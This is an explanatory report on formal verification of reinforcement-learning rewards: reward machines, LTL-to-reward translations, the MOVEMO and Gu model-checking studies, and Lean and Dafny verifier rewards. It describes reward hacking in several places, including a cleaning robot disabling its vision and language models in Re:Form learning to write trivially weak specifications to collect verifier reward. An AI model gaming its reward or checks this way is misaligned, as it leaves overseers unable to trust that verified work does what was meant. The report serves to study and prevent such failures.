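# Formally verified reward functions, reward shaping and reward models learned from human feedback

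## What a reward function is and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns this reward, as a number, to what the agent does at each step, or to a whole run or answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models. In the basic setting, the agent receives no description of its task other than these rewards, so they have to reflect everything the designer cares about.

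Reward values that look sensible can still encourage the wrong behavior. *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues) gives the example of a cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any dirt, it may learn to disable its own vision. If it earns reward each time it cleans something up, it may learn to make a mess first. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns high reward without doing what the designer intended.

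Formal verification means proving mathematically that a piece of software meets a precise specification. It is appealing because a proof covers every possible input, not just the sample that a test covers (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). But people use the phrase "verified reward" for several different results, which support different conclusions about what the agent will do.

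### Agents, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a finite set of states S, an initial state, a finite set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An ordinary reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition.

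A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history of the run, though many policies depend only on the current state. The learner is usually given the states and actions but not P. It must learn good behaviour from samples, which it collects by resetting a simulator or the physical system and stepping it forward one action at a time.

The total that the agent tries to make large is the return. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The convention here is that the reward on the nth step has weight γ^(n−1), so the first reward counts in full:

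G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

(Alur and colleagues number the first step 0 and write γ^i, which gives the same weights.) A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Training pushes a policy towards higher expected return, but may stop well short of the optimum. Some theoretical work replaces the discounted sum with the limit average, which is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without bound. The limit average does not favour earlier rewards over later ones.

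All this rests on the reward hypothesis, the working assumption that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, credit it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman.

### The coffee task

For example, suppose a robot must fetch coffee, deliver it to an office and never touch a wet floor. It can choose between two routes. The dry route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The short route takes 8 steps, but with probability 0.3 the robot ends up on the wet floor, which ends the run without a delivery. The reward is 1 for delivery and 0 for every other step. The state must record the robot's location and whether it is carrying coffee.

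On the dry route the robot receives the reward on step 20, so the expected return is γ^19. On the short route it receives the reward on step 8 in seven runs out of ten, so the expected return is 0.7 × γ^7. With γ = 0.99 the dry route is better, at 0.826 against 0.652. With γ = 0.95 the short route is better, at 0.489 against 0.377, and the optimal policy puts the robot on the wet floor in three runs out of ten. The two routes have equal expected returns when γ^12 = 0.7, or γ ≈ 0.971.

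This reward has no coding error. The designer specified the delivery but left out the floor, so the choice of route depended on the discount factor.

### Three ways to supply a reward

One approach starts from a formal specification, which states the task in a language with exact mathematical meaning. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Software then derives the reward from the specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes this as a replacement for manual tuning. In its example, a delivery agent's reward is derived from the requirement to eventually deliver the package while always avoiding collisions.

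Another approach is to set the reward values by hand, watch what the agent learns, and adjust them. Designers often add small intermediate rewards, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task has little to learn from. This is called reward shaping. Abel and Herrmann call the added rewards "breadcrumbs". In their chess example, the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the breadcrumbs are 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. Such additions can change which behaviour is optimal. Capturing eight pawns, two bishops and a queen yields 1.7, more than the win itself, so unless future rewards are steeply discounted, an agent does better by capturing these pieces before giving checkmate than by giving it at once. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

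In the remaining approach, people compare or rate examples of what the agent does instead of describing the behaviour they want. A neural network called the reward model is trained on these judgements to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and its output serves as the reward. This suits tasks where people recognise a good result more easily than they can define one.

### Proofs about a reward

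Formal verification in connection with a reward may mean a proof about the reward's numbers, about the policies that maximise it, or about individual outputs that earned it. In this report, these are called a property check, a translation guarantee and a verifier reward, respectively.

A property check is a proof that a reward function satisfies a stated requirement on every input of a model. Mallozzi and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car. They wrote the reward as a set of state machines, with one or more for each goal, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, holding 100 km/h on straights or avoiding damage. Each machine gave a reward according to the state the car was in. They stated requirements in a temporal logic and checked them with UPPAAL, a model checker (a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model). One requirement was that the speed reward is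 negative whenever the car is on a straight road and more than 10 km/h below its target speed. UPPAAL either confirms a requirement or returns a counterexample, in which case the designer repairs the reward and runs the check again. Their model had 6 machines with 21 states in total, and the checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward before giving it to the agent.

The proof covers a model in which each sensor signal can take only a limited set of values. A second tool translated this model into the program that gave the rewards during training, so the proof applies to that program only to the extent that the translation and the chosen ranges are faithful. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses the same model checker before training, when it can test whether the sensor data are accurate enough and whether the model contains any valid driving plan.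 If it contains none, training is pointless.

Checking a property of a reward function does not show how an agent trained on it will behave. The coffee reward satisfies a reasonable-looking requirement, that no step onto the wet floor ever earns a positive reward, but with γ = 0.95 its optimal policy still takes the short route. Alone on the track, the racing car trained on the checked reward kept to the centre 83.6% of the time, against 60.9% for a car trained on a benchmark reward. With opponents, it got stuck more often than the benchmark car, 37.2% against 29.7%, although the designers had written a goal specifically to prevent that.

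A translation guarantee does reach behaviour. It is a proof that a policy which maximises the reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the specification. Suppose the designer writes the coffee task as a formula: coffee eventually delivered, wet floor never touched. The dry route satisfies it with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.7, so a good translation must produce a reward under which the dry route is optimal. Alur and colleagues define the general case. The translation is a computable procedure that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the specification φ and a labelling function, the component that decides which basic facts (such as "wet") are true in a given state. It returns a new objective φ′, typically a reward, such that for every possible transition function P the resulting process M satisfies

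Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ).

Π_opt is the set of optimal policies, so the condition means that every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification. This is demanding because it must hold for every possible transition function. The learner does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so the translation cannot use them.

The coffee task shows how hard that is to meet with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the original reward favours the dry route. If the chance of ending on the wet floor drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of γ at which the two routes tie rises to about 0.991, so the same reward with γ = 0.99 now favours the short route. For any fixed γ below 1, the reward favours the short route once the risk is small enough. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that no translation of this kind turns every LTL formula into a discounted reward, even when the reward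 can depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a translation does exist for limit-average rewards, provided that a reward machine (a finite-state automaton that reads events and gives rewards on its transitions) supplies the memory.

*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) contains a theorem that, for any given MDP, there are a discount factor and reward bound for which the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This is compatible with the negative result because the discount factor and bound are chosen after the MDP is fixed. In the coffee task, any γ above 0.971 and below 1 is suitable, but calculating that range requires knowing the 0.3.

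A verifier reward, by contrast, is one the agent receives when a proof checker or program verifier accepts its output. In the proof checker Lean, a small trusted kernel checks every detail of a proof (*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, 2025). *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) bases a language model's outcome reward on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, and adds rewards for individual steps. Tan similarly uses a verifier to reward programs written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written contract.

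Here the theorem covers one output at a time. If Dafny accepts a program, that program meets its contract, but this does not guarantee that the next program the model writes will. In Tan's multi-turn training on a cleaned-up set of tasks, the share of attempts that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, so more than two thirds of the trained model's attempts still failed.

### Verifying the trained policy

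None of these results establishes what a particular trained agent will do. Even a translation guarantee is about optimal policies, and a trained policy may not be optimal, as Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) stress in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. They write that methods for learning from LTL tasks typically give no guarantee that the policy at hand satisfies the specification with any given probability, except possibly when the states and actions are finite.

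The direct remedy is to verify the policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys this as a separate field from the use of specifications in training. The verifier takes the finished policy, a model of the environment and the specification, but not the reward. For example, a coffee robot that always takes the short route satisfies its formula with probability 0.7, whichever reward it trained on.

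*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) shows why the direct check is useful. A language model wrote the weights of small policy networks, and the model checker Storm computed the exact probability that each policy met its requirement, rather than estimating it from simulated runs. In one case, a round of repair on a dataset of optimal actions raised a policy's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate its requirement. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the repaired version. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met the requirement again.

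Abate and colleagues showed how to get this kind of proof from rewards. Their certificate is a non-negative function of the state. On average, it falls by at least a fixed amount whenever the system is in a state that requires a response, and it does not rise while the response is pending. A non-negative quantity cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so if the system keeps entering states that require a response, then with probability 1 responses keep occurring. They prove that with a suitable reward, and under some conditions on the policy, the certificate is 1/(1−γ) minus the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. So far they have tested this on finite grid worlds, although the theorems also cover continuous state spaces.

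### Verification and validation

Every proof described so far starts from a specification that somebody wrote. Validation is finding out whether that specification, or a reward, expresses what its author meant, and no proof from the specification can settle the question. Tan describes the consequence: if the specification is subtly wrong or incomplete, the proof goes through and the bug survives. (Usage varies. Manganaris and colleagues count the search for inputs that violate a specification as a validation method; in the sense used here that is a weak form of verification, because it takes the specification as correct.)

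Suppose the designer of the coffee robot writes only the second half of the requirement, that the robot never touches a wet floor. A robot that never moves satisfies this with probability 1, and a model checker will confirm it. Even if the formula is complete, the labelling function might count a floor as wet only when a warning sign stands on it. The proof then doesn't cover wet floors without a sign.

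Formalising a theorem's statement correctly can take longer than outsiders expect. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* treats this as a separate job from proving the theorem. Someone has to choose the definitions and the level of generality when translating an informal theorem into Lean, and only the proof that follows can be checked automatically. Tan cites a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics, in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one key theorem.

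The problem grows when a model writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trained language models to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded them when the verifier showed that the code and the specification were consistent. The models learned to write specifications so weak that the code satisfied them trivially, so the researchers had to add a reward for stronger specifications.

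Confirming that a check's code runs does not show that the check matches the task. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes a system called Code-as-Monitor that confirms that the code for each check it generates runs, but does not compare the check with what the task requires. The survey contrasts it with Eureka, which uses a language model to write candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well their policies score on a separate measure of task success. This tests the reward against the task, provided that measure is correct.

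## The case for writing rewards as formal specifications

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) begin their case in *Reward Machines* with the fact that someone has to program every reward function, even for a robot that acts in the real world. Designers usually give the reward function to the learning algorithm as a black box, so the agent sees the reward for each step but not the stages and conditions the programmer had in mind. Since the programmer had to write these down anyway, Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide them from the agent.

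People who come from formal verification also favor specifications because they are explicit. A colleague who reads the coffee robot's formula can see whether it mentions the wet floor, whereas a reward of 1 for delivery looks the same whether the designer considered the floor or forgot it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, adds that people's goals for an agent are often qualitative, and that carelessly converting them into numbers can produce policies nobody wanted. Linear temporal logic lets a designer state directly that a robot should reach a goal while avoiding hazards, or repeat a task periodically.

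Specifications also compose. To require mail delivery as well as coffee, the designer joins the new requirement to the old one with "and". The longer formula never accepts a run that the shorter one rejected. A hand-written sum of rewards doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough reward for the mail can outweigh a penalty for crossing the wet floor.

The main appeal of writing rewards as formal specifications is the ability to prove things about the resulting policy. In *Lecture 2*, on reward machines, Alechina and Logan claim that a logical specification guarantees a policy that conforms to it, and makes behaviour easier to explain and perhaps quicker to learn. The theorems by Alur and colleagues and by Abate and colleagues in the previous section are part of the same effort, as is the work of Calin Belta and others on generating rewards from temporal logic. How far the guarantee extends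 depends on the steps used to turn the formula into a reward.

### From a formula to an automaton

An LTL formula describes a sequence of moments, at each of which certain basic facts are true. For the coffee robot the facts are *coffee* (it is at the coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *wet* (it is on a wet floor). *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines LTL's grammar with "not", "or" and two operators about time. "Next φ" is true if φ is true from the following moment. "ψ until φ" is true if φ holds at some moment and ψ holds at every moment before it. The more familiar "eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

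The coffee task then reads:

eventually (*coffee* and eventually *office*) and always not *wet*

The nesting requires the robot to visit the office after the coffee machine. "Eventually *coffee* and eventually *office*" would also accept a robot that visited the office first and then stayed at the coffee machine.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, so under this formula the robot would have to stay off wet floors forever, even after the delivery. But runs in the coffee task end when the robot delivers the coffee or steps on a wet floor. Alechina and Logan use a variant for finite sequences, in which "always" means "until the run ends". Any formula in this variant converts into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as events arrive and accepts a run if it finishes in an accepting state. Free tools such as Spot and LTLf2DFA do the conversion.

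For the coffee task the automaton has to remember very little: whether the robot has fetched the coffee, and whether the run has ended in delivery or failure. This takes four states. A reward machine is the same automaton with a reward on each transition:

| State | Facts at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | *wet* | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | *coffee*, not *wet* | u₁ | 0 |
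| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | *wet* | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | *office*, not *wet* | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues use almost the same machine as their running example, with breakable decorations in place of the wet floor. They define a reward machine as a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of states, here u₀ and u₁. The machine starts in u₀, and F is the set of terminal states, here "delivered" and "failed". The function δᵤ takes the current state and the set of facts that are true, and returns the next state. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns a number. In the general version, δᵣ gives each state a reward function over steps in the environment. Such a machine could reward a robot for speed on its way to the coffee and for smoothness on its way back.

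The machine never sees the environment directly, only the facts that the labelling function reports at each step.

### Learning on the product

Under this reward machine, the reward depends on history. A step into the office earns 1 if the robot has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not. The robot's location is the same in both cases, so a learner that observes only the location cannot tell them apart.

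The remedy is to let the policy depend on the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u the state of the machine. The set of these pairs is the product of the two state sets. If the office floor has 40 squares, the coffee task has 80 pairs in which the run is still going. The process on the pairs is again an ordinary MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that each policy has the same expected return in this MDP as in the original task with its machine. Any standard learning algorithm therefore applies.

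Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting well afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves this estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward, (s′, u′) is the next pair and the maximum is over the next action a′. If the run has just ended, it moves the estimate towards r alone. The 1 for delivery enters the table at the office door. Over many runs it spreads backwards, losing a factor γ at each step, to the coffee machine in state u₁ and from there to the start in state u₀.

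A learning algorithm with access to the machine can also learn more from each step. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee and receives no reward. The table above shows what the same step would have earned in state u₁, so the algorithm can add that case to its data as if it had happened. This is valid because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves. The machine can also supply shaping rewards. However, Alechina and Logan warn that the machine's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case.

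### The translation problem in numbers

The reward machine for the coffee task is correct in the sense that it gives a reward of 1 exactly when a run satisfies the formula, but maximizing its discounted return can still favor a policy that satisfies the formula less often. At γ = 0.9, the short route has an expected return of 0.7 × 0.9^7 = 0.335 and the dry route has 0.9^19 = 0.135, so the optimal policy takes the short route even though it violates the specification more often. The dry route has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.971, the threshold from the previous section. This happens because the discounted return depends on how soon the coffee arrives as well as how likely it is to arrive, while the formula depends only on whether it arrives.

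A penalty K for reaching the wet floor can fix this, but how large K must be depends on the risk of reaching it. If the robot reaches the wet floor on the eighth step, the short route with a risk of 0.3 now returns 0.9^7 × (0.7 − 0.3K), which is below 0.135 once K exceeds about 1.4. If the risk is 0.1, K has to exceed 6.2, and if it is 0.01, K has to exceed about 71. No finite K works for every risk, so a designer who doesn't know the risk cannot choose K.

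Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of −∞ for a violation. They state that any optimal policy then satisfies the specification, if it can be satisfied. In the coffee task this works at every γ, since any chance of a wet floor makes the expected return −∞.

However, the claim needs more conditions than the lecture states. If every route carries some risk, every attempt has a return of −∞, so the best policy is to stand still for a return of 0, even if one route succeeds 99 times in 100. The penalty also covers only the failures that the automaton registers. Suppose the short route has no wet floor but has a door that locks the robot in a dry room in three runs out of ten. The robot has not touched a wet floor, so there is no penalty, and the returns are again 0.335 and 0.135. The guarantee holds if every action has only one possible outcome. It also holds without discounting, provided that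 some policy can satisfy the specification with certainty.

### A translation that failed and its repair

Some tasks never finish. A patrol robot, for example, may have to keep visiting a room forever. An automaton for such a task accepts a run based on which transitions occur infinitely often, rather than on whether the run reaches a final state. A deterministic Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, transitions in B occur only finitely often and some transition in G occurs infinitely often.

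In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed a reward that seems to follow directly from this definition. The designer picks a pair and assigns a reward of R₊ to each transition in G, a penalty of R₋ to each transition in B, and 0 to the rest. They claimed that if any policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, then for some pair the optimal policies also satisfy it with probability 1, provided that R₋/R₊ is high enough and γ is close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with two small examples.

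One example is a two-by-two grid. The agent can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The two cells next to the start are good, and the one diagonally opposite is forbidden. The specification is to settle in either good cell forever and never enter the forbidden one. The agent is certain to satisfy this if it goes once and then rests. But the automaton has a separate pair for each good cell, and the reward comes from only one pair. If the agent lands in the other good cell, resting there earns no positive reward, so the optimal policy moves on and risks the forbidden cell. That policy satisfies the specification with probability 1/(2 − p) if the reward comes from one pair and 1/(1 + p) if it comes from the other. For p = ½, both are 2/3.

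The other example needs only a single pair with B empty. Hahn and colleagues explain the problem by comparing two policies. One triggers an accepting transition every ten steps with certainty. The other has an even chance of triggering one at every step and an even chance of never triggering any. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5. The specification requires only that accepting transitions never stop, so the first policy is better, because it is certain to satisfy the specification. As with the discounted coffee reward, the average depends on something the formula does not mention, in this case how often accepting transitions occur.

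Hahn and colleagues fix this by changing both the automaton and the reward. A Büchi automaton has no B sets, and it accepts a run if some accepting transition occurs infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every specification of this kind, so they use limit-deterministic ones, which can make nondeterministic choices early in the run but are deterministic afterwards. They then modify the product so that each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ. The agent earns an undiscounted reward only when the run ends this way, so it tries to maximize the probability of that ending. A policy that keeps triggering accepting transitions will eventually end the run this way, whether it triggers them at every step or every tenth. The reliable policy now scores 1 and the gamble 0.5. In the infinite version of the coffee task, where the automaton accepts repeatedly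 after a delivery, the dry route scores 1 and the short route 0.7.

A policy that triggers a few accepting transitions on its way to a dead end can still score too high. Hahn and colleagues prove that the excess is at most (1 − ζ) × f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the system enters the set of states where it will stay. When this bound is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, the policy with the highest score is optimal for the specification. A suitable ζ therefore always exists for a finite MDP. If some policy can satisfy the specification with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise the designer would have to know the transition probabilities to calculate a suitable ζ, as with γ in the coffee task.

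The experiments covered 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities that the learner found. One model with two branches shows a practical difficulty. The first branch has many accepting transitions and then fails, while the second has none until it settles into permanent success. In theory any ζ gives the right choice, but with small values of ζ, Q-learning rated the branches equally good after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting mixed policy satisfied the specification half the time. The estimate for the failing branch fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

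The mistake was to read rewards directly off the acceptance condition, not to use Rabin automata. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) points out that Rabin automata can now be converted without much difficulty into Büchi automata that are safe to use with MDPs. Choosing the constants remains a problem. Shao calls existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical, partly because it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantees depend, and partly because the methods need so much data. The limit-average translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* has no constant that depends on the environment, but the accompanying learning algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only in the limit.

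### MOVEMO and the racing car

A designer can also choose the reward values by hand and use formal methods to look for mistakes in them. Mallozzi and colleagues did this for their racing car in 2018 with MOVEMO. The designer draws the reward as state machines in UPPAAL and checks them. Software then converts them into a monitor, a Java program that runs beside the learning agent. The monitor follows the car's position, speed and damage, moves each machine to the matching state, and adds the machines' rewards into the single number the agent receives. It also records which states the car visits, so the designer can see how much time it spends in the middle of the road.

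The paper reports six machines in the model but describes at least seven: one each for lane position, speed and damage, and four for opponents' cars ahead, behind, left and right. So it is unclear whether the checked model included all four opponent machines.

The paper prints two of the checked properties. One is the requirement on the speed reward described in the previous section. The other should say, according to the accompanying text, that the total reward is positive when the car is in the centre of a straight road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. As printed, its premise contains both of these conditions:

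speederror < 10 and goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10

The paper does not define *speederror*. If it is the gap between the target speed and the actual speed, the premise requires that gap to be both below 10 and above 10. The premise is then never true, so the implication always holds, and UPPAAL would confirm the property for any reward, even one that penalized perfect driving. If *speederror* is instead the actual speed minus the target, the premise can be true only when the car is more than 10 km/h too slow. The property would then require a positive total reward for exactly the driving that the text excludes.

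This may be only a printing error, and the model may have contained the right formula. But the error is easy to make, and a proof will not reveal it. A simple safeguard is to use the model checker to check whether the premise is ever true in the model before checking whether the implication holds.

Mallozzi and colleagues compared the checked reward with a hand-written one that improved on an earlier version from Google. The hand-written reward was speed along the track, minus speed across it, minus speed times distance from the centre. They used the same learning algorithm with both rewards. The figures are averages over 100 trials, and in each trial the car had to learn to drive and complete 20 laps.

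| | Hand-written, alone | Checked, alone | Hand-written, opponents | Checked, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1312.7 | 925.7 |
| In centre of road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

When the car with the checked reward drove alone on the track, it finished in less than two thirds of the time and half the episodes. With opponents, it saved much less time and got stuck more often.

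The result does not show that the proof caused the gain, because the checked reward also contained far more information. It included a target speed, an incentive to slow down before bends, an extra penalty for steering the wrong way and an incentive to steer hard when the car was stuck. An unchecked reward with the same content might have done just as well. The checks did help to fix mistakes, but the paper does not report the more useful comparison, between the reward before those fixes and the reward after them. The figure for time in the centre also favours the checked reward, since the monitor measured it with the same state that rewarded the car for being there.

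### Property checks since 2018

Gu made a similar check in 2024 and reported his findings in more detail. In his example of a plausible driving reward that goes wrong, a car loses a little reward for each moment it waits and a lot for a collision. If a permanent obstacle blocks the only road, the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash, and the policy that earns the most reward is to drive into the obstacle.

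Gu's reward is a single automaton that scores safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. In normal driving all three scores rise. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters a state in which the safety score falls and the others stop rising. Gu used UPPAAL to check that the automaton enters the right state in each situation, and that the weighted total is never positive while the car is too close to an obstacle. The checks took less than 20 seconds and showed that some of his weights were wrong, because accumulated progress outweighed the punishment for unsafe driving.

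In his experiment, learning took 20 episodes and 15.1 seconds with the automaton, compared with 500 episodes and 310.8 seconds with an ordinary reward function. He had used the same checks to help choose the ordinary function's weights, so the difference probably comes from how the automaton guides the learner, not from verification. With a safety shield, which allows only actions already proved safe, learning took the same number of episodes and almost the same time under either reward.

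*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents an algorithm that checks the behavior a reward leads to. The algorithm takes an MDP and an obligation written in a probabilistic temporal logic, computes the policy that is optimal for the reward, and tests whether every history consistent with that policy meets the obligation. Given the coffee task with γ = 0.9 and the obligation to stay off wet floors, it would compute the short route and report a violation. Inspecting the reward values would not reveal this violation. However, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't have.

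Other recent work extends the idea to rewards for language models and rewards learned from people, so far with weaker results. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) combines scores for format, unit tests, property tests and the final answer, and states an ordering property that the total reward satisfies when each score lies between 0 and 1. It adds that the property may not hold for the normalised quantities used in training. This caveat matters for any property check, because training software often rescales rewards before using them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sketches a framework in Lean for certifying that a reward model learned from preferences obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. According to a comment in its code, a complete implementation would construct the utility function, so that part is still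 missing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means running the program that assigns the reward on many unusual inputs before training starts. Fuzzing can find mistakes without a formal model, but it cannot show that none remain.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Abate, argue for using specifications on a much larger scale, to give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The argument for it is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a capable system will meet others.

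This framework certifies the system's behaviour, so the proof would be just as useful if the system had learned from a hand-written reward or from human feedback. The argument therefore supports writing specifications, but it does not by itself support deriving the reward from them.

The usual objection is that nobody can write down what harm is. A wet floor is easy to specify, but a formula for "does not manipulate the user" would need definitions that philosophers and lawyers still argue about. Mallozzi and colleagues, who advocate formal methods, concede that partial knowledge of a changing environment makes any specification necessarily incomplete, and that it may be impossible to identify every constraint in a large environment. Andrew Dickson raises a related objection to the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols,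 and that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for proofs to cover the dangers that worry people most.

One reply is that a safety specification can avoid defining harm by describing a set of behaviours that are all harmless, even if it excludes many other harmless ones. A specification that confines a coffee robot to one dry corridor, for example, does not need to define injury. This seems right for machines with a narrow job, although it limits what they can do. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, which affects the world through what people do after reading its answers. Any set of answers that someone could prove harmless might be too small to be useful.

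By 2026 the verifier was the most developed of the three parts. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a range of solvers that take a trained policy and a safety property and return a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the policy can reach, or a list of the unsafe regions. But the proofs by Gross and by Abate and colleagues in the previous section are still small-scale. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* is a proposal for the world model.

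## The case for using proof checkers and program verifiers as the reward

A proof about a coffee robot is only as reliable as its model of the building. Mathematics and software avoid this problem because proofs and programs can be written in a formal language. When a language model writes a proof in Lean or a program in Dafny, the checker examines the proof or program directly, rather than a model of it.

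Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, often millions of them. Human raters are slow and can miss a wrong step in a long argument, and a reward model only predicts what raters would say. A proof checker checks every proof without a rater and accepts it only if each step is valid. It also works on problems that nobody has solved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual ways of checking mathematics written in ordinary language, which compare the final answer with a known solution or use software that nobody can fully trust to compare the steps with a reference proof.

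### How Lean and Dafny check an output

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is a term of that type, meaning a data structure that encodes the whole argument. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel checks that the function has the right type.

People rarely write these terms by hand. They use tactics, small programs that transform the current goal and build the term in the background. A faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel still checks the finished term. A false theorem can still get through if its proof uses *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps, or assumes extra axioms. Hubert and colleagues therefore reject any step that uses *sorry*, and check at the end that the proof relies only on the three axioms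 built into Lean.

Dafny checks a program against conditions the programmer writes. The precondition specifies what inputs the program accepts, and the postcondition specifies what must be true of the result. *Re:Form* gives the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. The precondition is n ≥ −1 and the postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, where s is the result. A loop also needs an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. In this example the invariant is s = i(i − 1)/2, where i is the next number to add. Adding i to s gives i(i + 1)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop ends when i = n + 1, and the invariant then becomes the postcondition.

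Dafny turns these claims into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Dafny never runs the program, so the result covers every input that the precondition allows. However, the software that has to be trusted is much larger than Lean's kernel. Z3 also sometimes fails to prove a true claim, so a correct program can earn no reward.

### One training step

A common way to train on these verdicts is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use it for models that write Dafny specifications. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, eight in their case. The checker scores each one, and the algorithm calculates how far each score rᵢ is from the group's average:

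Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Aᵢ is the output's advantage. Suppose the prompt is a theorem and Lean accepts two of the eight proofs. An accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each accepted proof and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each rejected one.

The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the two accepted proofs more likely and the six rejected ones less likely. It limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. With Huang and colleagues' setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once an accepted output's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, or a rejected output's falls below 0.8 times. A further penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. The next step uses fresh samples.

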